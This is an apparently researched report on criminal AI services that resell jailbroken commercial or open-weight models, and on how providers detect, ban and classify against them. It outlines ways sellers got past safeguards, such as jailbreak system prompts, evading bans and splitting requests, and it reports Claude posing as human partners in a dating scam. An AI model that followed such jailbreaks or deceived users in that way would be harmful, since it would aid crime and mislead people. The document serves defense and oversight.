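The original WormGPT was reportedly built on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021. According to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, its creator claimed to have trained it further on malware data. After it closed, other sellers used the name. Simonovich, who works for the security company Cato Networks, got access to two of these newer products, both chatbots on the messaging service Telegram. A seller called xzin0vich had advertised one in October 2024, and a seller called keanu had advertised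 the other in February 2025. The evidence on what the later WormGPTs run on comes only from the chatbots themselves.

Simonovich used jailbreaks to ask the chatbots which models they ran on. Keanu's chatbot answered that it ran on Grok, and its system prompt was written to get past Grok's safeguards. A few days later, the prompt had changed and included instructions not to reveal it, which suggests that the seller had noticed the leak. The system prompt of xzin0vich's chatbot included an instruction not to answer like "the standard Mixtral model", which a seller would have little reason to write for any other model. The chatbot also gave correct details of Mixtral's architecture, but these are public, so another model could have repeated them. Mixtral is an open-weight model, so xzin0vich may have run it without its developer, Mistral AI, being able to see how it was used.

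A Russian-speaking hacker called Trim sells a jailbreak service, and the evidence for what it runs on is Trim's own word. In *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, Maor (2026), who also works for Cato, follows Trim's posts on a Russian-language crime forum. Trim first posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude, which Maor dates to March 13, 2026, and Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, dates to March 31. On June 21 Trim advertised AI Pentest Checker, which scans websites for weaknesses. Trim says that Claude Opus 4.8 works on the most serious findings, an open-weight model called GLM-5 writes reports on how to exploit them, and 14 conventional scanning tools do the rest.

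Trim also wrote that the instructions for Opus came from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5. Maor considers such a leak enormously significant, because an attacker who knows the exact rules can write prompts that get around them. That seems overstated, because Fable 5's safeguards also include its training and separate classifiers, which don't depend on keeping the prompt secret, and Trim was using the text with a different model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted malicious operations on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026, but found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos.

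The sellers of MessiahGPT and Luciferus both claim to have their own models, but nobody has confirmed either claim. MessiahGPT's seller says its model was trained on material such as dark-web archives and leaked documents, with no safety training. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) states flatly that the service is not a jailbreak of a commercial model, but concedes that outsiders can't verify the technical claims, which is the safer statement. Xanthorox's seller also described custom models in detail.

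Luciferus supposedly runs on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. The security company Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it uses Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). Sophos points out that training a new language model takes a great deal of expertise, data and computing power, while adapting an open one is much easier. The same reasoning applies to MessiahGPT, which offers 50 free questions and then charges as little as $8 a month.

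| Service, with date of the research | Price | Backend model | Main evidence | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keanu's WormGPT, June 2025 | Not known | Grok | The chatbot's answers and system prompt | None reported |
| Xzin0vich's WormGPT, June 2025 | Not known | Mixtral | The chatbot's system prompt and answers | None reported |
| Xanthorox, February 2026 | $300 a month | Several, including Gemini | Google's own investigation | Google confirmed the misuse and disabled the accounts it identified |
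| Trim's AI Pentest Checker, July 2026 | Free for the first 50 testers | Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5 | The seller's forum posts | None reported |
| Kriminal, August 2026 | $12.99 to $99 a month | Mainly Grok | The website's code, supported by the chatbot's answers | No public word by August 19 on whether Grok's provider had acted |
| MessiahGPT, August 2026 | From $8 a month | Unknown | Only the seller's claim | No known provider |
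| Luciferus, September 2026 | $35 to $75 a month on the forum, $22 to $47.14 on its website | Possibly Qwen | A low-confidence assessment by Sophos | None reported |

Kriminal runs mainly on Grok and breaks its terms, which ban both jailbreaking and reselling the model's output, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026).

### Sellers' claims and tested abilities

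Few of the newer services have had even a basic independent test. Xanthorox had the most thorough one. Sancho and colleagues asked it for two programs that a malware author might want, including one to disguise code, and found both effective and easy to adapt. But the chatbot couldn't reach the internet, although its interface offered that option. It also had no information on fairly recent software flaws and no stolen data. The researchers didn't try to make phishing sites, because the seller threatened to close the account of anyone who did. They also couldn't test Agentex, a version that supposedly turns a request into a finished program.

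Sophos tested Luciferus with a single request for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely. The cheapest subscription returned source code with an explanation in Russian. Sophos didn't run the code, so the test shows only that the service will answer such a request. Simonovich got both WormGPTs to write a phishing email and a program to collect passwords, but doesn't report whether either would work.

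ThreatDown's investigation of Kriminal established who supplies it, but not how well it works. Its advertised features include writing exploits and compiling a dossier on a person for 55 to 90 cents, and buyers have only the seller's word for their quality. The claim that Trim can scan a website and produce a report in under ten minutes also comes from an advertisement. The conventional tools could do much of that work without Claude, so even a successful scan wouldn't show how much the jailbreak added.

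Claims of popularity need the same caution. ThreatDown calls Kriminal one of the most popular criminal AI tools, but the seller's website advertised only about 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. At the standard price of ten cents per message, those messages would have brought in about $1,840, though subscriptions could have earned more. Xzin0vich's Telegram channel had about 7,500 members, but joining a channel doesn't mean buying the product. Trim was still giving away access and looking for partners to help make money from it, so Maor's description of a commercial platform is premature.

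Most of the companies behind this research sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to make criminal AI sound dangerous and widespread. Trend Micro's article on Xanthorox promotes the company's filter for AI traffic, and Simonovich's article recommends several Cato products. The findings about backends are easier to believe because they make the services look less impressive. Google benefits instead from showing that it has caught the people misusing Gemini.

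Academic research on the newer services is scarcer, and some of it has ties to the threat-intelligence industry. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) analysed more than 160 conversations about AI on cybercrime forums over seven months and found growing curiosity. Their data came from a threat-intelligence platform, and Paquette works for Flare Systems, a threat-intelligence company. Curiosity on a forum also doesn't show how many people pay for a service or keep paying after the first month.

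### What happens when a provider withdraws the model

When OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 on January 4, 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. OpenAI did this to replace old models, not to fight crime, but it ended a third of the services Lin and colleagues had obtained. BadGPT and EscapeGPT were also unavailable by March 2024 because their websites had shut down. XXXGPT, FreedomGPT and the two jailbreak prompts were still available.

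Retiring a model is harder for a seller to get around than banning an account, because a banned seller can open another account and keep using the same model. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT had relied on models that needed no jailbreak, so once those models were retired, their sellers would have had to find a jailbreak for a newer model and keep it working. But retiring a model also takes it away from every honest customer, so a provider can't sensibly do it to stop a single criminal service.

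In March 2024, 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up, including those for services that no longer worked. In 2026, Trellix found a DarkGPT offered in Russian Telegram channels, though it may share only its name with the 2023 DarkGPT. Operators therefore can't infer much about a service's backend from a familiar name, and shutting down one service called WormGPT doesn't affect the next one with that name.

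Sellers can protect themselves by using several backends. If Grok's provider cut off Kriminal, the operators could try to move its chats to another model they already offer. They would then have to adapt their jailbreak to that model, which might refuse more often. ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is resilient because each supplier sees only its own part of the business. This is true of its payment processor, which can't tell what a customer has bought, but less true of Grok's provider, which receives Kriminal's system prompt with every chat and can stop the main product without help from the other suppliers.

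Dependence on a provider also limits what a seller can offer. Sancho and colleagues suggest that Xanthorox lacked internet access because visits to malicious sites might have alerted Google, though it could equally have been a fault, since the option produced an error message. A seller who allows the most obviously criminal uses risks losing the account that serves all its customers. That risk might also be why Xanthorox banned phishing sites, although the seller attributed its restrictions to the law.

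An open-weight model removes this risk. The seller of Luciferus presents it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude, and Sophos considers a local uncensored model more stable because no provider can repair its safeguards. Trim's guide recommended an uncensored copy of GLM-5 for requests that Claude refused. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes one attacker who abandoned a model that refused and finished the task with an uncensored one.

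Sancho and colleagues give two reasons why many sellers still accept the risk of a ban: commercial models gave better answers than local ones, and renting them cost less than running comparable hardware. Open-weight models have since improved a good deal, so quality is now a weaker reason. Cost still favours renting for a small seller, who can pay a provider per request instead of keeping expensive machines running for a few customers.

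A seller's claim to be independent of providers also needs checking. Trellix describes APEX AI, an attack-planning program that its seller advertises as self-hosted, and concludes that no provider could see its use or ban its users. That follows only if the model itself runs on the buyer's machine. Xanthorox's seller also advertised it as self-hosted, but it sent requests to Google. A program on a buyer's own computer can also send requests to a provider, which can then cut it off like any other wrapper.

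## How can an operator detect and cut off a tool that uses its models?

An operator is most likely to find a jailbreak tool by comparing requests over time and across accounts, because any one request can look harmless. Closing the accounts stops the tool at once, but its maker may return within days. The effect lasts longer when the operator identifies who is behind the accounts and makes new accounts hard to get.

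### What a tool's traffic looks like

A tool with many customers repeatedly sends the same hidden instructions, followed by questions from different people on unrelated subjects. If the instructions contain a jailbreak, the provider's classifiers will probably also flag an unusually large share of the tool's requests.

Anthropic's threat report for September 2026 describes a new account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. It had a randomly generated email address, and its logins came through the same intermediary servers as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. No single clue would have been enough, since many honest people use odd email addresses or send a lot of messages.

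Legitimate products share many of these features. A travel assistant also sends the same instructions with every request and may serve thousands of people through one account. Repeated instructions are therefore mostly evidence that the account runs a product. The wording of the instructions and the share of flagged requests are better evidence of what the product is for.

System prompts can also mislead an operator. Anthropic found a China-based studio running more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played supposedly human partners. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. The system prompt read like that of an ordinary role-play app, and neither the deception nor how the studio made money from it was visible in any single exchange. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange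 that Anthropic sampled. This was a scam rather than a jailbreak tool, but a jailbreak tool with innocent-looking instructions would be just as hard to recognise from single requests.

A maker can also spread requests over many accounts. The best figures on this come from illicit distillation, in which a company secretly trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. Distillation serves a different purpose from jailbreaking for customers, but it often depends on the same kind of reseller networks. Anthropic attributed several distillation campaigns to Chinese AI companies. Dividing its totals evenly among the accounts gives a rough idea of how busy each one was.

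| Company | Accounts | Requests | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million on the busiest day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 in ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |

Six requests a day is light use for one person. An operator that only looked for unusually busy accounts might have caught Alibaba's but would have missed Moonshot's. The operator has to group accounts by shared features, such as their instructions or the network they connect through. Anthropic searches metadata (information about an account or request other than its text) for signs of a reseller network, then tries to trace the whole network to one organisation instead of banning the accounts one by one.

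### Two chances to stop a generator

A provider that runs both a jailbreak generator's attacker model and its target model can refuse or flag the request to write a jailbreak, and if it misses that, it can still notice the attempts when they reach the target. It can't see the attempts if another company runs the target, and it can't see the requests if the user writes the attacks with an open-weight model on their own hardware.

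Attempts aimed at the target are easier to notice because most of them fail. In one distillation case, a company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to get at the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. In a search like this, an operator can see thousands of related failures before the main attack begins if it keeps records long enough to connect them.

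Requests to write attacks are harder to judge because red-teamers make them too. One request for a jailbreak is weak evidence of misuse, but an account that asks for hundreds of versions of the same forbidden request, and keeps reporting which ones failed, deserves a closer look unless its owner has permission to test the target. A provider that runs both the model writing the attacks and the model being attacked could also compare the attacks one account receives with the prompts another account sends. A match would connect the two accounts even if they had different names and payment cards.

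### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides this work into five stages: detect the activity, investigate it, attribute it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, and use the findings to strengthen the safeguards. Detection can also start outside the company's own software. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company began investigating a Cambodia-based group after a lead from WhatsApp. In *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI linked some banned accounts to Russian-speaking criminals because it saw them post evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups.

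Automatic flags need checking because jailbreak tools are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and 100 of them run jailbreak tools. Its detector catches 90% of the tools and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts. It would flag 90 tools and about 1,000 honest customers, so banning every flagged account would cut off about 11 honest customers for each tool.

Suppose a second, independent check keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the wrong ones. That leaves 81 tools and about ten honest customers, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining flags are correct. However, the two checks together miss 19 of the 100 tools, ten at the first and nine at the second.

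The result depends on the second check being independent of the first. If the detector flags a security company because its requests mention malware, another program that reads the same requests will probably make the same mistake. If the second check kept 30% of the wrong flags instead of 1%, about 300 honest customers would remain flagged, nearly four for every tool. A better check uses different evidence, such as payment records or what a person finds out about the customer's business.

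Linking accounts can uncover some of the tools the detector missed. If the detector catches only one of a maker's ten accounts, that account can lead investigators to the other nine. But if it flags an account by mistake, linking can extend the mistake to unrelated customers, because people in the same large office or on the same VPN service may share a network address.

An operator can match its response to the strength of the evidence. A warning does little harm to an honest customer, and OpenAI already sends one before it withdraws an organisation's access to its newer models. Anthropic can require proof of identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. Honest customers can clear up a false alarm this way, but only if they have suitable documents.

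An operator can also withdraw a single API key, which stops the software that uses it without closing the account. This is the right remedy when someone has stolen the key. Anthropic found that a French-speaking hacktivist had run a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and that a criminal group had used one company's key for about three weeks. In both cases the requests appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. Replacing a stolen key interrupts its owner's work only briefly and avoids punishing the victim by closing their account.

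### What providers have disclosed

Anthropic publishes the largest ban counts. It banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to the 2026 edition. These totals include every kind of violation, such as opening an account from an unsupported country, so they don't show how many jailbreak tools Anthropic stopped. The sixteenfold rise also doesn't mean 16 times as many abusers, because a single reseller with 5,000 fake accounts adds 5,000 to the total.

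Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only cases with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques thoroughly, so 832 is not the total number of accounts it banned for such activity.

Anthropic reports that after it closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in these pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so several companies apparently used the same resellers. Closing one reseller's accounts can therefore disrupt more than one operation.

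In another case, a platform gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic noticed the platform in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and told other AI companies and the authorities. The platform's operator was back within days. Within weeks, its developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and its customers were still reaching Claude through partner services that kept no records.

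The platform's developers also responded to refusals by routing sensitive requests to other companies' models, which were more likely to answer them. Anthropic's safeguards therefore kept some of the work away from Claude but didn't stop it.

OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. A network may have a handful of accounts or hundreds, so this figure can't be compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI has also seen banned users return. Its full report describes a probable Russian influence operation that came back and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models.

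OpenAI's later reports give more reasons for companies to share what they find. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that abusers rarely use only one platform and may use different models at different stages. Abusers can also incriminate themselves. *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed some of the group's security precautions.

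Google has said less about scale in its announcements. Late in 2025 it reported disabling the accounts and projects of people who had misused its models. A project is the unit in which a developer keeps software and its keys, so disabling it can stop a tool directly. In February and May 2026 Google again reported disabling accounts, but gave no totals. According to Security Affairs' *Google*, the February findings included a black market in stolen API keys. Such a market helps explain how a criminal service can keep running after a ban.

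In one of these campaigns, Anthropic found a group, probably Russian spies, using Claude in attacks that included taking over hotel WiFi systems to infect guests' devices. In July 2026 Microsoft published a report on the WiFi method, which it called CaptiveCrunch, with evidence from the victims' side. A model provider sees the attacker's requests and a company that supplies the victims' software can see the damage, so each can help the other recognise a case.

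These companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel, so they are probably more sophisticated than typical misuse. The reports are good evidence that providers find and close large operations, but the number of banned accounts can't show how many tools a company missed.

### Identity checks

The easiest way around a ban is to open another account, and identity checks slow this down. They can also tie a ban to a person, who then needs someone else's identity to return.

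According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks only some users to verify their identity, either when they want certain capabilities or as part of its checks for abuse. An individual needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and a phone with a camera, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

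Determined criminals can get past such checks. Anthropic's September report describes a group that automated identity checks on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and also tricked people into completing genuine checks so that it could use the verified sessions. The same kind of fraud could work against an AI company, though these weren't checks for access to Claude. A criminal with a stolen API key doesn't need to pass a check at all, because the key's owner has already passed any that were required.

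Identity checks are therefore most useful against people with limited time and money. Many jailbreak tool makers are probably in that position, since a wrapper takes little skill to build and may earn very little.

Some users object to handing over a passport to use a chatbot, and TechRadar reported worries about how Anthropic would store and use the data. Anthropic says it uses the documents only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and doesn't train models on them. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when necessary, for example during an appeal. This reduces the number of copies, but the stored documents could still be stolen. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* also notes that Anthropic hadn't specified which uses would trigger a check, so customers couldn't easily know in advance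 whether they would need one.

### Fewer restrictions for vetted security workers

A provider that knows who its customers are can also relax its safeguards for those with a legitimate need. Without vetting, it must either block high-risk security work for defenders or allow it for everyone. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block much of this work, including penetration testing, until the company has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

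In April 2026, OpenAI began putting less emphasis on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI planned to expand its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), it argued that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

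According to OpenAI's help pages, the programme had three levels when GPT-5.5 was the current model. Anyone could use the standard version to review and repair code. Verified defenders could also analyse malware and confirm that a weakness was real. A separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorised attacks on systems, such as penetration testing, and came with stronger checks on the user and the account.

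An approved account is valuable to a thief, so OpenAI now requires individuals in the programme to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that proves the account's owner is present. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave September 1, 2026 as the deadline, while OpenAI's help page gives October 1 for existing members. Anyone who doesn't comply can still use ChatGPT with its ordinary restrictions.

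Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also has three tiers. Anthropic says that organisations using its API or Enterprise plan can apply for any tier, while people on individual and Team plans can apply for one of them, Defense Access. Because the programme involves data retention, customers with a no-retention agreement could set up a separate workspace for security work and keep the agreement for everything else.

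Vetting could also make jailbreak tools easier to find. If professional testers work through approved accounts, they should cause fewer false alarms among ordinary accounts. A larger share of the remaining jailbreak attempts will then be abuse, though some will still come from curious people and from independent researchers who couldn't get approval.

The main objection to vetting is that it favours people who are already recognised. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described Claude blocking their work in the morning and Anthropic approving their application that afternoon. Judging by the people accepted early on, the researcher thought approval depended on public work connected to a specific organisation, such as published research or conference talks. That is a sensible way to recognise professionals quickly, but it is hard on beginners and people whose employers don't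 let them publish.

OpenAI's programme has also had problems with its checks. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a support worker told an applicant that staff couldn't explain or override a failed check, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. Another thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), includes a user who had approved access until August 19 and then suddenly lost it. The website then displayed that it couldn't verify the user's identity or that the account was ineligible. These individual complaints can't show how common the failures are, but without retries, even a small technical fault will lead to a lasting exclusion.

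### Keeping records for 30 days

Many business customers had zero data retention, meaning the operator kept no prompts or answers after processing them. Classifiers could still check each request as it arrived, but the operator couldn't compare past requests to look for a pattern.

Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models on June 9, 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company now keeps prompts and answers from these models for 30 days. One of its reasons is that a generator may attack with hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, each of which looks like a single odd request when viewed alone. The rule made little difference to consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

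For businesses it was a much bigger change. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* objected that the rule overrode no-retention agreements customers had already negotiated, and that Anthropic decided what counted as acceptable risk without real public governance. Banks, hospitals and law firms may also have legal duties that limit who can hold their data. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and thought it could lose business if competitors didn't follow.

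Anthropic first responded by limiting access to the records. Its staff can't read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag, and each access goes into a log that they can't alter. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires a longer period. In a statement on the government-ordered suspension of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic acknowledged that the policy had real drawbacks but argued that it needed the records to study and counter jailbreaks.

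These limits didn't satisfy every customer, and Anthropic then designed a different system with more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how a business can keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches the records for patterns over time and sends any warning to the customer. The customer's own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the records.

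This works well when the customer is a victim who will want to know, such as a bank whose API key was stolen and used for a jailbreak tool. But if the customer runs the tool, the warning goes to the person responsible. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering the system only to eligible organisations, and its real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to their traffic.

OpenAI took another approach in August 2026. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which also looks for patterns in records that the customer controls, but sends OpenAI the type and severity of the activity it finds. OpenAI can then act against a dishonest customer without seeing the text.

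The drawback is that OpenAI can't read the text to check whether a flag is correct. Human review is often the second check that distinguishes a few jailbreak tools from a thousand honest customers, but here it depends on the customer's cooperation. Honest customers can appeal by sharing the relevant records, but they may have to reveal the confidential material the system was supposed to protect.

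OpenAI holds API records for up to 30 days by default and approves exceptions case by case. According to its developer documentation, it can take the stronger step of withdrawing the no-retention option from a specific customer for particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read requests that classifiers have flagged. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which is fair to honest businesses but also gives dishonest customers a warning.

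By November 2026 Anthropic had partly restored no-retention access. *Covered Models* lists 30 days as the default retention period for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but eligible businesses can temporarily use all three without retention while they wait for the new system. The exception is for a company's internal applications, which should exclude someone who sells a wrapper to the public. Some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their own business customers, so Anthropic also has to trust those companies to choose their customers carefully.

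### Access through cloud companies and partners

Resold access makes it harder to identify users and keep records. After Anthropic banned the accounts it could find, the virus researchers' platform kept reaching Claude through partner services with no-retention agreements. Anthropic could see that the partner was a legitimate business but knew much less about the partner's customers.

The 30-day rule is meant to apply wherever a customer buys access to the models, including Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry and Anthropic's own service. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, however, the cloud company stores the records. This may reassure a customer who already trusts Amazon or Google with its data, but it can also make it harder to link the requests of a tool that spreads them over several clouds.

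Resellers can often identify customers that the provider can't, so a provider can make resellers responsible for enforcing its policies. OpenAI, for example, makes customers with no-retention agreements responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. This works only as well as these companies enforce the policies, and they lose revenue when they cut off a paying customer.

### Wrongful bans and people without documents

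Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans. Neither figure is the rate of mistaken bans, because the people who appeal are not a representative sample. They are more likely to have a good case, since the owner of 5,000 fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, but some honest users give up without appealing.

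The share of successful appeals has risen. No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful bans, cites Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025, when the company banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, a success rate of about 3%. The increase could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026, reviewed appeals more carefully, or both. The campaign wants every appeal to receive a real review, a real reason and a way to regain access.

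Anthropic lets banned users appeal through a form, and consumers banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export or delete their data. These measures help less when a business's product stops working while it waits for an answer. A ban on a whole organisation also affects employees who did nothing wrong. Warning a customer first, or withdrawing one key, is therefore easiest to justify when many people depend on the account.

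An appeal also can't help people who lack the required documents. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs, photocopies, student cards or temporary paper IDs. Someone with an expired passport, or a refugee who has lost theirs, may therefore be unable to pass a check that an automated system triggered by mistake. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a help form to people who still can't verify their identity, but it lists no alternative to a government photo ID.

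OpenAI's vetted access requires users to pay for a plan and a security key, and some users have found that a valid ID isn't enough. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user complained in 2025 that the outside verifier had accepted their ID but OpenAI still refused access, gave no reason and didn't allow another attempt.

Providers could reduce this harm by accepting other evidence for lower-risk uses, such as a long record of ordinary use or a guarantee from an employer or university. Both are easier to fake than a passport, so they are less suitable for the most dangerous capabilities. When an ordinary account has one doubtful flag, temporarily limiting it and having a person review it would usually be fairer than demanding a document the user may not have.

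## How well can an operator block a technique once it circulates?

An operator that has examples of a jailbreak can often block most uses of it within a day or two. Variants are harder to stop, and a stricter block usually catches more harmless requests. The delay before the operator learns of the technique can matter more than the time it takes to respond. Users kept one jailbreak on Discord for more than three months before it reached public websites, so an operator that first found it there would have been months late even with a one-day fix.

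### How a safety classifier learns what to block

Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so a provider can respond faster by updating a separate safety classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic trains one. Staff first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. It might allow explanations of school chemistry but not advice on purifying restricted chemicals.

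A model without safety training then writes thousands of requests and answers of both kinds. Software translates and rewords these and adds known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise forbidden subjects when they are disguised. Another model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The classifier trains on all of this and on harmless material from other sources. To cover a new danger, staff can edit the constitution and generate more examples.

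The first version had two classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it, updated its score after every token (a word or part of a word), and stopped the answer if the score rose too high. This system needs correct software as well as good classifiers. During one test, a software bug let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and for a while a tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak.

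### Where the threshold sits

A classifier scores each request, and the operator sets the threshold above which the system blocks it. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. With a high threshold, the classifier might catch 90% of the harmful requests and block 0.05% of the others, so it would miss 100 harmful requests and block about 500 harmless ones. With a lower threshold, it might catch 99% and block 1% of the others, so it would miss only 10 harmful requests but block nearly 10,000 harmless ones. Blocking that many harmless requests could be justified to stop help with biological weapons, but probably not to stop clumsy phishing emails.

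Sharma and colleagues first limited how many harmless requests the system could refuse in several test sets, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. The first is prohibited work, such as writing ransomware. The second is high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as developing exploits, which Anthropic also blocks. The third is low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic considers this work mostly acceptable, but its classifiers still block a large fraction of it. The fourth is benign work, such as debugging, which the classifiers should allow but sometimes block by mistake.

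Operators can stop many jailbreaks by keeping a safety margin, which means also blocking requests that are probably harmless. The margin works because many jailbreaks only make a request look somewhat safer than it is. However, it also blocks honest users, especially security workers, whose ordinary requests resemble an attacker's.

### Constitutional Classifiers against human testers

Anthropic's first prototype was very hard to jailbreak but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's.

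Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. On a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but it was more noticeable for chemistry questions. A version covering all four kinds of weapon had a false alarm rate of about 1.74%, so a classifier for a narrow subject can be much less intrusive.

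A public challenge in February 2025 was a harder test. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the same research, 339 people got past at least one of the challenge's eight questions, and together they spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four participants got past all eight, but only in the last two days of the seven-day challenge, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

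Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate users who kept triggering them and fix any weakness. The first point is less reassuring for other kinds of misuse, because the maker of a jailbreak tool can judge a phishing email by reading it or a piece of code by running it.

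Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal in the earlier test, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). Willison's objection is stronger for most of the jailbreak tools on sale, because a customer who wants a phishing email needs only one answer.

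### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the first system. An attacker could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and have the model put them together, or have the model disguise its answer so that a classifier reading only the answer would miss the meaning. Both methods tend to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. A safeguard that pushes attackers towards these methods can therefore make a jailbreak less useful even when it doesn't stop it.

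The researchers replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and the answer together. It made attacks harder but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they added a small classifier that checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the larger classifier.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already produces that activity. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combined the scores from both.

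| System | Computing cost, relative to the first generation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

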